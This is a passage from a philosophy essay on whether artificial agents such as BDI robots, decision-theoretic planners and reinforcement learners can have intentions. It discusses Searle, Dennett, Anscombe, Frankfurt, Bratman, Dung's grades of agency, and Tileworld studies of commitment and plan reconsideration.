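This sounds as if the robot merely expects to be in B, and some philosophers worry that the theory turns desires into a kind of belief. Wilson and colleagues reply that the two sets of probabilities play different roles. The robot can be sure that it is at the start, still prefer to be in B, and act to get there. This is a good reply because if the camera shows that the robot is at the start, its belief changes but its preference doesn't, which is the difference that the tests for tracking and target are designed to detect. The designer may call both of them probabilities, but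 the label doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter what a BDI programmer calls the goal store.

An active-inference agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Roughly, expected free energy is low when a policy is likely to lead to preferred observations and to reduce the agent's uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the role of uncertainty with a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. Once the agent enters an arm, it has to stay there, but it can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it get the cheese. It visits the cue anyway, because doing so gives it one bit of information, and then goes to the cheese.

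A reward-maximising agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to visit the cue. If it looked two steps ahead and kept a belief state, it would also go there first, because knowing where the cheese is raises the reward it can expect. Active inference agents value information directly, while reward maximisers value it for what it leads to. The maze shows this difference, but it does not show that reinforcement learners lack something agency requires.

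Wilson and colleagues also propose measuring agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. At the start of the maze, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because going left and going right look the same to it in advance. In an arm it has none, because its actions don't change what it observes. After the cue, its three actions have three distinct results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues treat 0, 1 and 1.58 bits as low, intermediate and high agency.

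Empowerment seems to measure how much control an agent has in its present situation, not whether it is an agent. The animal in the trap still has its beliefs and still wants the cheese. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that if we count only the actions an agent would choose given its preferences, an agent that loves cheese never has any empowerment, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. On that version of the measure, an agent counts as less of an agent when its goals determine its actions more firmly.

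## The case that none of these systems has intentions of its own

A bold BDI robot has states that track the grid, set a target, steer its movements and hold it to its choice. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the robot intends to reach hole B. The goal might belong only to the person who built the robot, or the robot might lack something every real agent has.

### Borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind. His argument is about intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. Both beliefs and intentions have it. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and an intention to reach hole B has to be about hole B, so a robot whose states were not about anything could not have intentions.

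In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man uses the rules to match the shapes and passes back other shapes, which Chinese speakers read as sensible answers. He does everything a computer running the same rules would do, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle thinks that adding a camera and wheels would change nothing, because some of the man's symbols could come from the camera and others could control a motor without his knowing what any of them stood for. Searle holds that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain.

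A computer's symbols do mean something to the people who use them. *Screwdriver Philosophy* explains Searle's distinction between intrinsic features and those that depend on people. An electron has its mass whether or not anyone exists to measure it, whereas a piece of metal is a screwdriver only relative to people who make or use it as one. For Searle, the entry "reach B" in the robot's intention store is likewise about the hole only because a programmer interprets it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and contrast it with the original intentionality of human thought. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a similar view of action, on which the Mars rovers merely extend the agency of the engineers who built them, even when a rover's behaviour surprises those engineers.

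Searle's argument applies to all three designs, since they all run programs. The objection that a machine's symbols get their meaning from people is strongest against the BDI robot, because its programmer chose the symbol for B and wrote the recipe for getting there. A trained network, by contrast, may have states that nobody chose or named.

Dennett replies that human intentionality is derived too. He starts with a vending machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight can trigger that state by mistake. If the owner ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight, the state now indicates balboas, and a US quarter triggers it by mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state is about must depend on what the machine is for.

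Dennett then asks us to imagine someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. She has her body frozen and builds a robot to carry and protect it. For hundreds of years the robot will have to find power, avoid dangers and plan for situations she could not foresee. All of its goals derive from hers. Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection built our bodies as machines for preserving genes. If a goal's origin can make it borrowed, then our goals are borrowed too, so a goal can be borrowed and still be real. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being astonished that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, when the biology behind it was not controversial.

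Genes don't want anything, so we did not borrow our goals from them. But if a mindless process can produce creatures with goals of their own, it is hard to see why a maker with a mind could not. Suppose an engineer builds one robot, and blind selection among random programs produces an exact duplicate. A sceptic who relies only on the argument that a robot borrows its goals from its maker has to say that the duplicate might have goals of its own but the engineer's robot could not.

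Searle can avoid this result by denying original intentionality to both robots, because neither has a brain or anything with the same causal powers. But then his case depends on the claim that intentionality requires those powers, and where the goals came from no longer matters. He presents that claim as empirical, but we cannot check whether a robot has the features of the brain that produce intentionality until we know what they are.

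### Having something at stake

Some biologists and cognitive scientists have a more definite idea of what robots lack. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, require an agent to be an individual, to be the active source of what it does, and to act by its own norms. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no norm, so they are not actions. A kitten needs warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

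The condition of individuality excludes anything that counts as one thing only because an observer finds it useful to group its parts, as when a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace". Barandiaran and colleagues think that we usually pick out robots in much the same way. A robot's frame holds its parts together, and an observer judges how well the whole performs, but the robot does nothing to make itself a single thing. A cell does, because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, and each reaction would run down without the membrane and the other reactions. The cell therefore has to keep doing certain things to exist, and its norms come from this need, since it can fail to do them whether or not anyone is watching.

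Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses similar ideas to argue that no algorithm is an agent. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their most basic goal, which nobody gave them, is to carry on doing so. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even if it learns, because people supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger adds that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, since the enzymes that read its genes are themselves products of those genes. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all.

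This argument is most damaging to reinforcement learning, because the learner's reward comes from outside. In the other two designs, the standard of success is at least stored inside the robot. A reinforcement learner that earns no reward gets a zero and starts the next run in the same condition as before.

We might try to give the robot a stake by putting a charger in hole B and letting its battery run down, so that it has to reach B to keep moving. But a robot with a flat battery still has its wheels, chips and program, and someone could recharge it a year later, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. The robot still would not qualify as an agent under the definition in *Defining Agency*, because its parts don't depend on its activity to last.

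Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that AI systems already meet all three conditions: they distinguish themselves from their environment because their programs have to interact with it, they use computing resources to affect it, and they pursue a programmed goal such as maximising reward. This does not answer Barandiaran and colleagues, who reject goals that a designer imposes, including programmed ones.

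It is better to question whether agency requires self-maintenance at all. *Agency as a functional kind* requires only that an agent can model outcomes, and it explicitly allows for artificial agents. Even Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive. They allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain themselves as a cell does.

Self-maintenance also seems to have little to do with intention. The bacterium has no plan, even though its survival is at stake, while the BDI robot can plan without having any stake in the outcome. Jaeger says that the agency of living things requires neither cognition nor intention, so he cannot think that intention consists of self-maintenance. He could still say that self-maintenance is a precondition for intention, on the grounds that goals have to originate somewhere and only organisms can originate them.

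People, however, often have goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and some die for their goals. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives and other members of the species, and treats suicide as a special case. But someone who plans to go to the theatre on Friday has an intention of her own even if the play does nothing for her survival or her family's. Perhaps she can have intentions only because she is alive. To show that, Jaeger would have to explain why a state that played the same role in a machine would not be an intention, and pointing out that all known planners are organisms would not be enough.

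### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe distinguished intentional actions by what agents know about them. If we ask a man why he is ringing a bell and he says he didn't know he was ringing it, he rejects the question, and he is not ringing the bell intentionally. If he says he is calling the family to dinner, or even that he has no particular reason, he accepts the question. He also knows what he is doing without having to watch his arm, which Anscombe called practical knowledge. When this knowledge doesn't match what happens, the mistake is in the action, as when a shopper puts the wrong thing in the basket.

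Wong (2025) explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the answer to "Why?" only has to be available to the agent from her own point of view, and that she need not have been rehearsing it as she acted.

Suppose we ask each robot why it is moving east. The BDI robot can trace the move to a recipe, and the recipe to "reach B", without using its camera. If its wheels slip, it can record an error in the movement and leave the plan unchanged. This is closer to practical knowledge than one might expect of a machine. The decision-theoretic robot can report that B scored higher than A. The model-free learner has only a value for going east, so it would have to observe several of its trips, as we would, to discover that they end at B. Anscombe's condition is therefore hardest for reinforcement learners to meet, or at least for those without a model.

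The sceptic may say, returning to Searle's argument, that the BDI robot only retrieves a line of text and knows nothing. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised a different objection in 1981. She held that forming an intention means thinking something like "I shall do A", which takes a first-person perspective that no amount of third-person information can provide. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he didn't know that he himself was the killer. Baker concluded that computers cannot act, since all they do is process information according to rules.

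Berkich objects that this asks too much even of people. When a caveman called Thog sees a sabre-toothed tiger, he scrambles up the nearest tree. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", the tiger would probably catch him. Thog needs to represent himself, but not to reflect on himself. A robot can do something similar. If its map shows two robots, it can't use the map until one of them is marked as the one that moves when its own wheels turn. Adding the mark is an ordinary engineering task and doesn't require self-consciousness.

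Animals and small children also fail the strict versions of this test. Wong points out that if acting requires the ability to give reasons, only human beings are real agents, and it becomes hard to say when an infant turns into one. Baker later accommodated them by distinguishing the full first-person perspective, which involves a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one that infants and dogs have. A dog that wants a bone it has buried remembers where the bone is and digs there, reasoning from its own position without any concept of itself.

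Anscombe was also less strict than the tradition that followed her. She thought animals could have intentions without being able to express them, and discussed a cat stalking a bird. If the cat can intend to catch the bird, a robot's inability to say what it is doing does not prove that it has no intentions. Practical knowledge may well distinguish adult human action from everything else, but we cannot use it to decide whether the robot is more like the cat or the thermostat.

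### Endorsing one's desires

Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper that people also have desires about their desires, and that they identify with some of their desires and reject others. He described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. When the addict takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will is moving him. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) illustrates the idea with food. A dog may simply eat when it is hungry, whereas a person can ask why she eats under stress, decide that anxiety should not drive her eating, and adopt a policy for dinner.

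The robot with written-in utilities has the most trouble here, because it can judge its utilities only by those same utilities. Suppose we let it choose whether to swap them, so that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. It predicts that after the swap it would go to A, which is worth less than B by its present utilities, so it refuses. If we had originally given it the swapped numbers, it would have refused to change those too. Its approval is automatic, so it isn't evidence about whether the goal is really the robot's.

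An open-minded BDI robot does a little better, because it can drop an intention that no longer serves its goals, but it can't assess the goals themselves. A programmer could add a way to do this, such as a rule that deletes any goal whose pursuit would damage the floor. The robot would then reject some of its goals, but the programmer would have written both the goals and the rule.

The same difficulty arises for people. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should represent the person any better than an ordinary desire. A woman's upbringing may have given her both her ambition and her approval of it. If the ambition becomes her own only when she endorses it, we can ask what makes the endorsement her own, and a further endorsement would raise the same question. So endorsement alone does not settle whether a goal is a person's or a robot's own.

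Frankfurt accepted that all non-human animals and very young children fail his test. He called them "wantons", creatures that do not care which of their desires moves them. But his test was for being a person with free will, and he did not deny that wantons have desires and act on them. The spider in his example guides its own movements across the table without reflecting on anything. The boundary between wantons and persons may also be less sharp than he thought. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, report that many animals seem to have a limited ability to represent their own mental states.

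A toddler who goes to another room to fetch her shoes has settled on getting them and looks for a way to do it, without asking whether she approves of wanting them. Bratman's kind of intention does not depend on Frankfurt's condition, though that condition may be right for full human agency.

### Given goals and learned goals

Much of the sceptic's case depends on the designer having chosen the goal. Learning might weaken that case, which is one reason Dretske and Butlin made learning a condition of agency.

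Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue that learned abilities belong to an agent in a way that other dispositions do not. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and it did nothing to become so. A musician becomes skilled by practising and responding to feedback, and her playing gets worse if she stops. They compare a traditional rule-based chess program to the glass, because its rules don't change even if an opponent keeps beating it with the same strategy. A reinforcement learner acquires its abilities by trying things and adjusting to the results, so they class those abilities with the musician's.

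Kasirzadeh and McGeer also accept that an exact physical duplicate of the musician could play at once. This suggests that practice is how creatures acquire abilities, but that a system could acquire them another way. A goal can also be a creature's own without being learned, as a newborn baby's hunger is.

Our Q-learner also learned only how to reach a goal it was given. It discovered the value of going east, but its designer had already set the reward at B. Jaeger could fairly say that this learning doesn't make the goal any less the designer's.

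Jaeger's objection is weaker when training produces a goal that nobody chose, as when a robot learns to seek red things because the rewarded hole was always red. The robot cannot have borrowed this goal from its designer, because she never had it. Jaeger might call it a fault, since the robot no longer does what she wanted. But people who use contraception are not doing what natural selection shaped sex for, and we do not conclude that their goals belong to somebody else.

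Learning also weakens the objection that a robot's states borrow their meaning from its programmers, since trained perception ties those states to the world without a programmer's labels, but it does not give the robot anything to lose.

### Agency by degrees

Several philosophers have stopped looking for a single line between agents and everything else, given cases as varied as bacteria, dogs, toddlers and robots. Longin argues that strict theories of agency exclude every artificial system and loose ones include them all, so neither kind can describe how machines differ.

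Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

1. Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, describing the system as having goals helps to predict it, as on Dennett's intentional stance. At a higher level, the system represents the value of outcomes separately from what its actions lead to.
2. Autonomy: it can start acting without a prompt. A more autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
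3. Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else's help.
4. Planning: it has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others, and can look further ahead.
5. Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung uses the word differently from Searle, and suggests that acting for reasons may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and approve or reject them.

Our robots all have the same efficacy, since they have the same wheels. None of them can reflect on its reasons, so none counts as acting for reasons in this demanding sense. They differ on the other three dimensions:

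| Robot | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-in utilities | high | low | none |
| BDI with programmed plans | high | low | none |
| Q-learner | low | higher | some |
| Model-based learner | high | higher | some |

For Dung, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The model-based learner therefore has more agency than any of the others. The Q-learner and the BDI robot cannot be ranked, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

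Dung gives the BDI robot no credit for planning, although it stores plans and carries them out, because he follows Butlin in not counting planning that is entirely hard-wired. His reason is that planning adds to agency only when it is flexible. But he also wants his account to be neutral about where a system's abilities came from, so that both evolution and engineering can produce agents, and excluding hard-wired planning fits badly with that aim. Flexibility is worth measuring, but a robot can search a map flexibly regardless of who drew the map.

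Long and colleagues distinguish three levels of agency. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do, and these states work together to turn perception into behaviour. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational agent can also ask whether those beliefs, desires and intentions are justified, and can adopt principles to live by. The BDI robot's structure fits the description of an intentional agent quite well. However, Long and colleagues leave open whether beliefs and desires have to involve conscious feeling. If they do, the robot may have neither.

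The choice of scale depends partly on its purpose. Long and colleagues want to know which systems might deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to identify systems that need closer oversight, so they grade them on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. They say explicitly that a system need not have mental states like ours to count as an agent.

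Distinguishing grades of agency is a good answer to anyone who uses Anscombe's or Frankfurt's condition to deny that machines can be agents at all. On this view, practical knowledge and reflective endorsement belong only to the more demanding kinds of agency. Dogs and toddlers can be agents without them, and in principle so could a robot.

Dung's account does not answer Searle or Jaeger. They deny that any amount of flexibility or planning turns borrowed goals into real ones, so a machine with a high score on every dimension would not change their minds. Dung assumes that artificial systems could be agents, because a theory that excluded them could not describe how they differ. But Searle and Jaeger can agree that machines differ and still deny that any of them has real goals.

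Dung offers two ways to understand his project. It may be practical, aiming at a concept of agency that is useful for comparing systems, in which case it changes the sceptic's question. Or it may aim to describe what agency really is, and treat the usefulness of the five dimensions as evidence that they are correct. That would answer the sceptic only if calling machines agents explained something that calling them sophisticated tools could not explain equally well.

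Dung's dimensions also leave out commitment, so a bold BDI robot and a cautious one get the same score on all five.

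## Is an intention anything more than a policy?

A bold robot keeps heading for hole B after a slightly better hole opens, while a cautious one switches. A reinforcement learner seems to need neither habit, because its policy already gives a move for every square and leaves it nothing to decide after training. If the BDI robot's intention to reach B is only the part of such a policy that leads to B, then the BDI robot has nothing that the learner lacks.

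### Translating plans into policies

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, worked out how the two correspond. They treat an intention as a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and a plan as the list of actions it has chosen to get there from its current state. A plan obeys a policy if, in every state the agent expects to pass through, the plan's next action is the one the policy gives for that state.

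On our grid, with both holes staying open and a discount of 0.9, the best policy sends the robot east from the start and from every square along the row to B. The plan "east, east, east, east" matches this policy. The plan "west, west", which leads to A, differs from it at both steps, because the policy sends the robot east even from the square next to A.

Simari and Parsons prove three propositions about a BDI agent and an optimal policy for the same world:

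1. Suppose actions always have their expected results and the agent can see which state it is in. If it always picks the most rewarding intention, and then the most rewarding plan for it, its plans obey the policy.
2. If actions can misfire, its plans still obey the policy, provided that it picks both the intention and the plan by maximising expected utility.
3. If the agent cannot see which state it is in, the second result still holds once we replace each state with a set of probabilities over states.

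They also assume that ties are broken the same way on both sides. The proofs are short because an agent that always makes the best choice will agree with a policy that always gives the best choice. But a BDI agent normally picks an intention first and looks for a plan afterwards. To be sure of picking the best intention, it would already have to know how long the best plan for each one takes and how likely that plan is to work. Suppose the robot chooses B because 10 is more than 6, then finds that crates force it into a ten-step detour. At a discount of 0.9, B is now worth only 3.9, against 5.4 for A. Simari and Parsons think this is why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

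We can also translate in the other direction, by giving the four moves in the robot's plan for reaching B the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every other move on the grid the value 0. A robot that always takes the move with the highest value will then follow the plan. A standard algorithm called value iteration can spread these values to the neighbouring squares, so that a robot knocked off the row finds its way back.

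Converting between policies and intentions loses something in each direction. A plan taken from a policy covers only one path instead of every state, so a robot that slips one square north has no next move and must find a new plan. A policy taken from a BDI agent matches the agent only as long as it keeps its present intention, which is why Simari and Parsons call the policy a "snapshot".

Suppose two robots of the same bold design stand on the same square, with holes B and C open. The first adopted B before C opened, so it heads for B. The second has just been switched on, so it compares the holes and heads for C. If a state consists of the robot's position and the open holes, both robots are in the same state, and no single policy describes them both. Adding "committed to B" or "not yet committed" to the state fixes this. A policy over these larger states reproduces both robots' behaviour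 exactly, but only because it takes the intention as an input. So being able to write a robot's behaviour as a policy doesn't show that the robot has no intentions.

The benefit of the extra input is less clear. In any MDP where the agent can see the state, some policy that depends only on the present state does as well as any policy that also depends on the past. An agent that has found such a policy gains nothing by remembering what it set out to do. If intentions are useful, it must be because of something this result leaves out, and the obvious candidate is the computation needed to find the policy.

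### Bold and cautious agents on Tileworld

Researchers have measured how reconsidering plans affects an agent's performance on Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built in 1990. Holes appear and vanish as the agent moves, and in the original version it scores by pushing tiles into them. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff removed the tiles, so that an agent scored by reaching a hole, and compared agents that reconsidered at different intervals. The cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, the bold agent only when it had finished its plan, and others every few ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

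Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and scored more for putting tiles in holes of the same shape. Instead of a timetable, her agents used the filter she had designed with Bratman and Israel. She tried 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

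More committed agents generally scored higher. As the world sped up, the gap between the most and least committed agents grew and then shrank, and it was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Pollack explains this curve by two opposing effects that both grow with the rate of change. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to consider them, so ignoring some of them helps more. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each missed opportunity hurts more. She never found the least committed agent ahead, even in the fastest worlds, whereas Kinny and Georgeff did. The two studies used different rules for reconsidering, which may explain the difference.

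If commitment helps an agent only because thinking takes time, it should stop helping when thinking takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge tested this in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) on a 20 by 20 grid, where making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Even when planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world was taking about 28 steps for each step the agent took.

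If reconsidering takes no time and is done well, an agent cannot lose by it, so the cautious agent must have been doing it badly. These agents always chose the nearest hole and ignored how long it would stay open. Suppose an agent is three steps from a hole that will close in four steps, when a new hole opens two steps behind it and stays open for a long time. The cautious agent turns back and reaches the new hole, but the old one is then five steps away and closes before it can return. The bold agent reaches the old hole first, walks five steps to the new one and scores twice. An agent that allowed for closing times would have done the same without any commitment. Cases like this probably explain part of the bold agent's lead. They suggest that commitment can make up for short-sighted choices as well as for slow thinking, and an ideal reasoner would have neither fault.

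Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decided for itself when to reconsider, by comparing the distance to its hole with a rough estimate of what deliberation might gain. When planning took no time, it beat both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it did about as well as the bold agent but moved much less.

### Plans against policies on a large grid

These experiments compared BDI agents only with one another. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons examined how far such agents fall short of the best possible policy. To find that policy, they had to treat each combination of the agent's position and the arrangement of holes as a separate state. An n by n grid has n² positions and 2^(n²) arrangements of holes, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. That is 4,608 states for a 3 by 3 grid, 1,048,576 for a 4 by 4 grid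 and about 10¹⁶ for a 7 by 7 grid.

They could solve the problem exactly only up to 4 by 4, so they tried shortcuts for larger grids. In one, the agent considered only the nearest hole, or the nearest two or three. With a single hole, a 7 by 7 grid has 49 × 49 = 2,401 states. In another, they fitted four solved 4 by 4 grids around the agent, overlapping by one row, to make a 7 by 7 window that moved with it.

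On the 7 by 7 grid, the best of these approximate MDP agents, which tracked three holes, beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent won even though it lost time whenever it made a plan. Its lead was large when the world changed slowly and small when it changed very fast.

Simari and Parsons describe the work as preliminary and their approximations as somewhat crude. The second result is also weak evidence for intentions, because the BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the agent with the moving window saw only three squares in each direction. The comparison was therefore between a rough method applied to the whole problem and an exact solution to a small part of it. To find out whether commitment helped, we would need a third agent that saw the whole grid, chose a hole by the same rough method as the BDI agent, and chose again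 at every step. Large problems are also less of an obstacle to policies than they were in 2004, since networks like DQN can learn a good policy without listing the states.

### Would an unlimited reasoner need intentions?

Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power does not need to filter its options before deliberating. He doubts that this applies to most of the planning we would want from a machine. Deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, or how to finish a half-written script, is too open-ended for brute computation.

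That is a practical point, but the philosophical question is one of principle. In *Thinking before Acting*, Roy (2008) quotes Savage's remark that an ideally rational person has only one decision to make, how to live, and could make it once and for all. She would choose a complete strategy at the start, so she would have no use for partial plans or a filter.

Roy argues that even she could use intentions in two ways, the first of which is to break ties. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay, and an intention to eat from the left one would save it. This is weak support for intentions, because a rule such as "take the first option on the list" would do just as well. The tie also disappears once the ass has taken a step towards one of the piles, so it needs no lasting commitment.

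The other use is coordination. Suppose two robots can fill a hole only together. If both go to B, each gets 10. If both go to A, each gets 6, and if they split up, neither gets anything. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Going to B together and going to A together are both equilibria, meaning that neither robot can do better by changing only its own choice. A robot that thinks the other has more than a 62.5% chance of going to A should go to A as well. More computing power doesn't help, because each robot's best choice depends on the other's, and the theory does not single out one equilibrium.

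In Roy's model, a robot can intend a joint outcome, such as both robots going to B. Each robot must intend only its favourites among the outcomes it can rationally expect, and must never make a choice that rules out everything it intends. Two robots that meet these conditions will both go to B, even if neither knows what the other intends. An economist could get the same result by adding the rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" to each robot's policy. Roy's "intention" is also weaker here than Bratman's, since each robot chooses once and has no chance to reconsider.

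The rule fails when the robots have different favourites. Suppose meeting at B gives the first robot 10 and the second 6, and meeting at A gives them 6 and 10. If each intends its own favourite, they will miss each other. Roy uses Bratman's idea that plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. The robots will meet if they share the aim of meeting, their more specific intentions mesh, and they act on those intentions. At least one robot must then accept an outcome other than its favourite.

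Bratman and David Velleman have proposed that a person who intends that "we" do something must also know that the others would intend it too if they knew that she did. In *Interpersonal Coordination and Epistemic Support for Intentions with We-Content* (2010), Roy casts doubt on whether such knowledge guarantees that the others will play their part. He constructs a case in which both players meet this condition and still fail to coordinate. The condition on the first player's intention is about what the second would do if she knew of it, and it is trivially satisfied because she doesn't know. The condition on the second player's intention is trivially satisfied too, because it applies only if the first player knows that the second is acting on her intention, and the second is not.

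Commitment over time matters if one robot moves later than the other. Suppose the first robot announces that it is going to B, and the second sets out to join it because it would get 6 there and nothing otherwise. Halfway there, a hole worth 11 opens beside the first robot, which can fill it alone. A robot that recalculates at every step turns aside to fill it and gets 11 instead of 10, while its partner gets nothing. If the partner had foreseen this, it would not have set out, and the first robot would have missed the 10 it expected from B. So the first robot may do better if it is built to do what it announces, provided its partner can tell that it will.

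If the two robots will meet again, a robot with an optimal policy can also keep its word, because the loss of future cooperation can outweigh the gain of 1. Commitment has an advantage only when the robots meet once and the partner can see how the first robot works. In that case, a first robot that always calculates its best action is a bad partner, because it will break its word to gain 1.

### Plans one would later be tempted to drop

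The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can carry out a plan because she has adopted it, even if she would otherwise come to prefer something else. He called this resolute choice and used it to defend people whose preferences violate the independence axiom, since an agent who keeps to a good plan cannot be led step by step into a loss.

A robot can face temptation on the grid even without a partner. Suppose it values a hole by dividing the reward by one plus the number of steps to the hole, which is roughly how people and animals discount delayed rewards. A small hole worth 6 is four steps away, and a large one worth 10 is six steps away along a route that passes close to the small one. At the start, the small hole is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the large one 10/7 = 1.43, so the robot sets out for the large hole. Three steps later, the small hole is one step away and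 worth 6/2 = 3, while the large one is three steps away and worth 10/4 = 2.5. If the robot recalculates at this point, it turns to the small hole.

A faster processor would not change this, because the robot's arithmetic is correct both times. The robot might foresee that it will turn aside and look for a route that avoids the small hole. If that route takes eight steps, the large hole is worth only 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so the robot should aim for the small one from the start. Only a resolute robot gets the outcome it initially ranked highest.

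A standard reinforcement learner never has this problem. With a constant discount of 0.9 per step, as the robot approaches, the values of both holes grow by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Resolve is useful to agents whose preferences shift predictably, as people's do, but a designer can avoid building a robot like that.

Richard Holton, a British philosopher, holds that a resolution is an intention someone forms in order to hold out against desires she expects to have. It works because she doesn't reconsider it. If a smoker who has resolved to stop reconsiders with a cigarette in front of her, she may come to believe that one more will do no harm. Holton thinks she can reasonably refuse to reconsider.

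Even a perfectly rational agent may be unable to resist temptation by reconsidering its plan. If the robot reopens the question three steps along, the small hole is better by its present values. McClennen would reply that agents who keep to their plans do better by the standard they accepted when they planned, but that will not persuade someone who thinks that only present preferences count. The dispute is therefore about whether an earlier decision can itself be a reason to act, and it would remain even if deliberation took no time or effort.

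Temptation may also be explained without intentions. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, considers such conflicts using concepts from reinforcement learning, including the contrast between model-based and model-free control. In a robot, for example, a habit might favour the small hole while a search through its model favours the large one. Whether the robot resists would then depend on which system controls the wheels. But something would have to keep the search in control for as long as the temptation lasted, and a state that did so would play much of the role of a resolution.

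### Does deciding come before planning?

The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* treats planning as simulation in a model and denies Bratman's claim that an agent first decides what to aim for and then works out how to get it. The model-based robot fits this description because the value it calculates for B already depends on the route, so it doesn't choose B before looking for a route. On this view, an intention can form no earlier than the plan.

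The robot that chose B before it knew about the crates supports this criticism, because an agent that settles on an end without considering the means will sometimes choose the wrong end. The abstract applies the same idea to small movements. A thirsty person can simulate both getting a drink and the angles through which her arm might move to pick it up. Reinforcement learning handles this difference in scale with "options", which are bundles of small actions that an agent can choose as a single unit.

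Bratman's defenders can reply that plans are partial. In an example of Cariani's, someone decides to cook pasta on Saturday and so has to buy the ingredients, but she has not settled how many grams of cheese to buy or in what order to put things in her trolley. She goes on reasoning about means for days, and her decision shapes that reasoning, because she now considers ways of making pasta rather than other things she might do that evening. She may well have thought about some of the means before she decided, but the three roles Bratman gives to intentions do not require all thought about means to come after the choice of an end. The simulation account describes a single round of planning, whereas Bratman is mainly interested in what carries over from one round to the next.

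Options also bring a kind of commitment back into reinforcement learning. An agent that has chosen the option "go to the next room" follows it until a stopping condition holds, without comparing the alternatives at every step, much as a bold robot does. Simari and Parsons suggest a similar arrangement, in which a plan takes the agent from room to room and a policy guides it inside each one. But Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who introduced options in 1999, proved that an agent with accurate values never does worse by interrupting an option whenever another has become more valuable. For a single agent with stable preferences, then, such commitment is again a way of coping with the agent's limits.

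Bratman also defends planning on grounds other than efficiency. In his lectures *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), he holds that planning contributes to our lives in constitutive as well as instrumental ways, and he connects it with self-governance. If being a planner is part of what it is to govern one's own life over time, a person with unlimited time to think would still lose something by giving up her plans. This may be true of people, but it is hard to apply to a robot whose only goals concern holes.

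### What would decide the question

People commit to plans where an agent following an optimal policy would not. *Intention beyond Desire* compares human choices with those of an optimal MDP model and describes four patterns found only in the humans. People kept to a plan despite setbacks, avoided paths that would tempt them to replan, settled on a plan gradually, and formed future plans before finishing the current one. In the journal version, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) treat this spontaneous commitment as a way to regulate conflicting desires.

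These patterns are good evidence that people do not simply follow the best policy for the task, but the patterns do not show why. Thinking usually takes effort, so people may commit out of habit even in a task where thinking is easy. The habit may instead have a social origin. In *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues explore the idea that people who decide alone still behave as if they had an audience, because they have learned to keep commitments in front of real partners.

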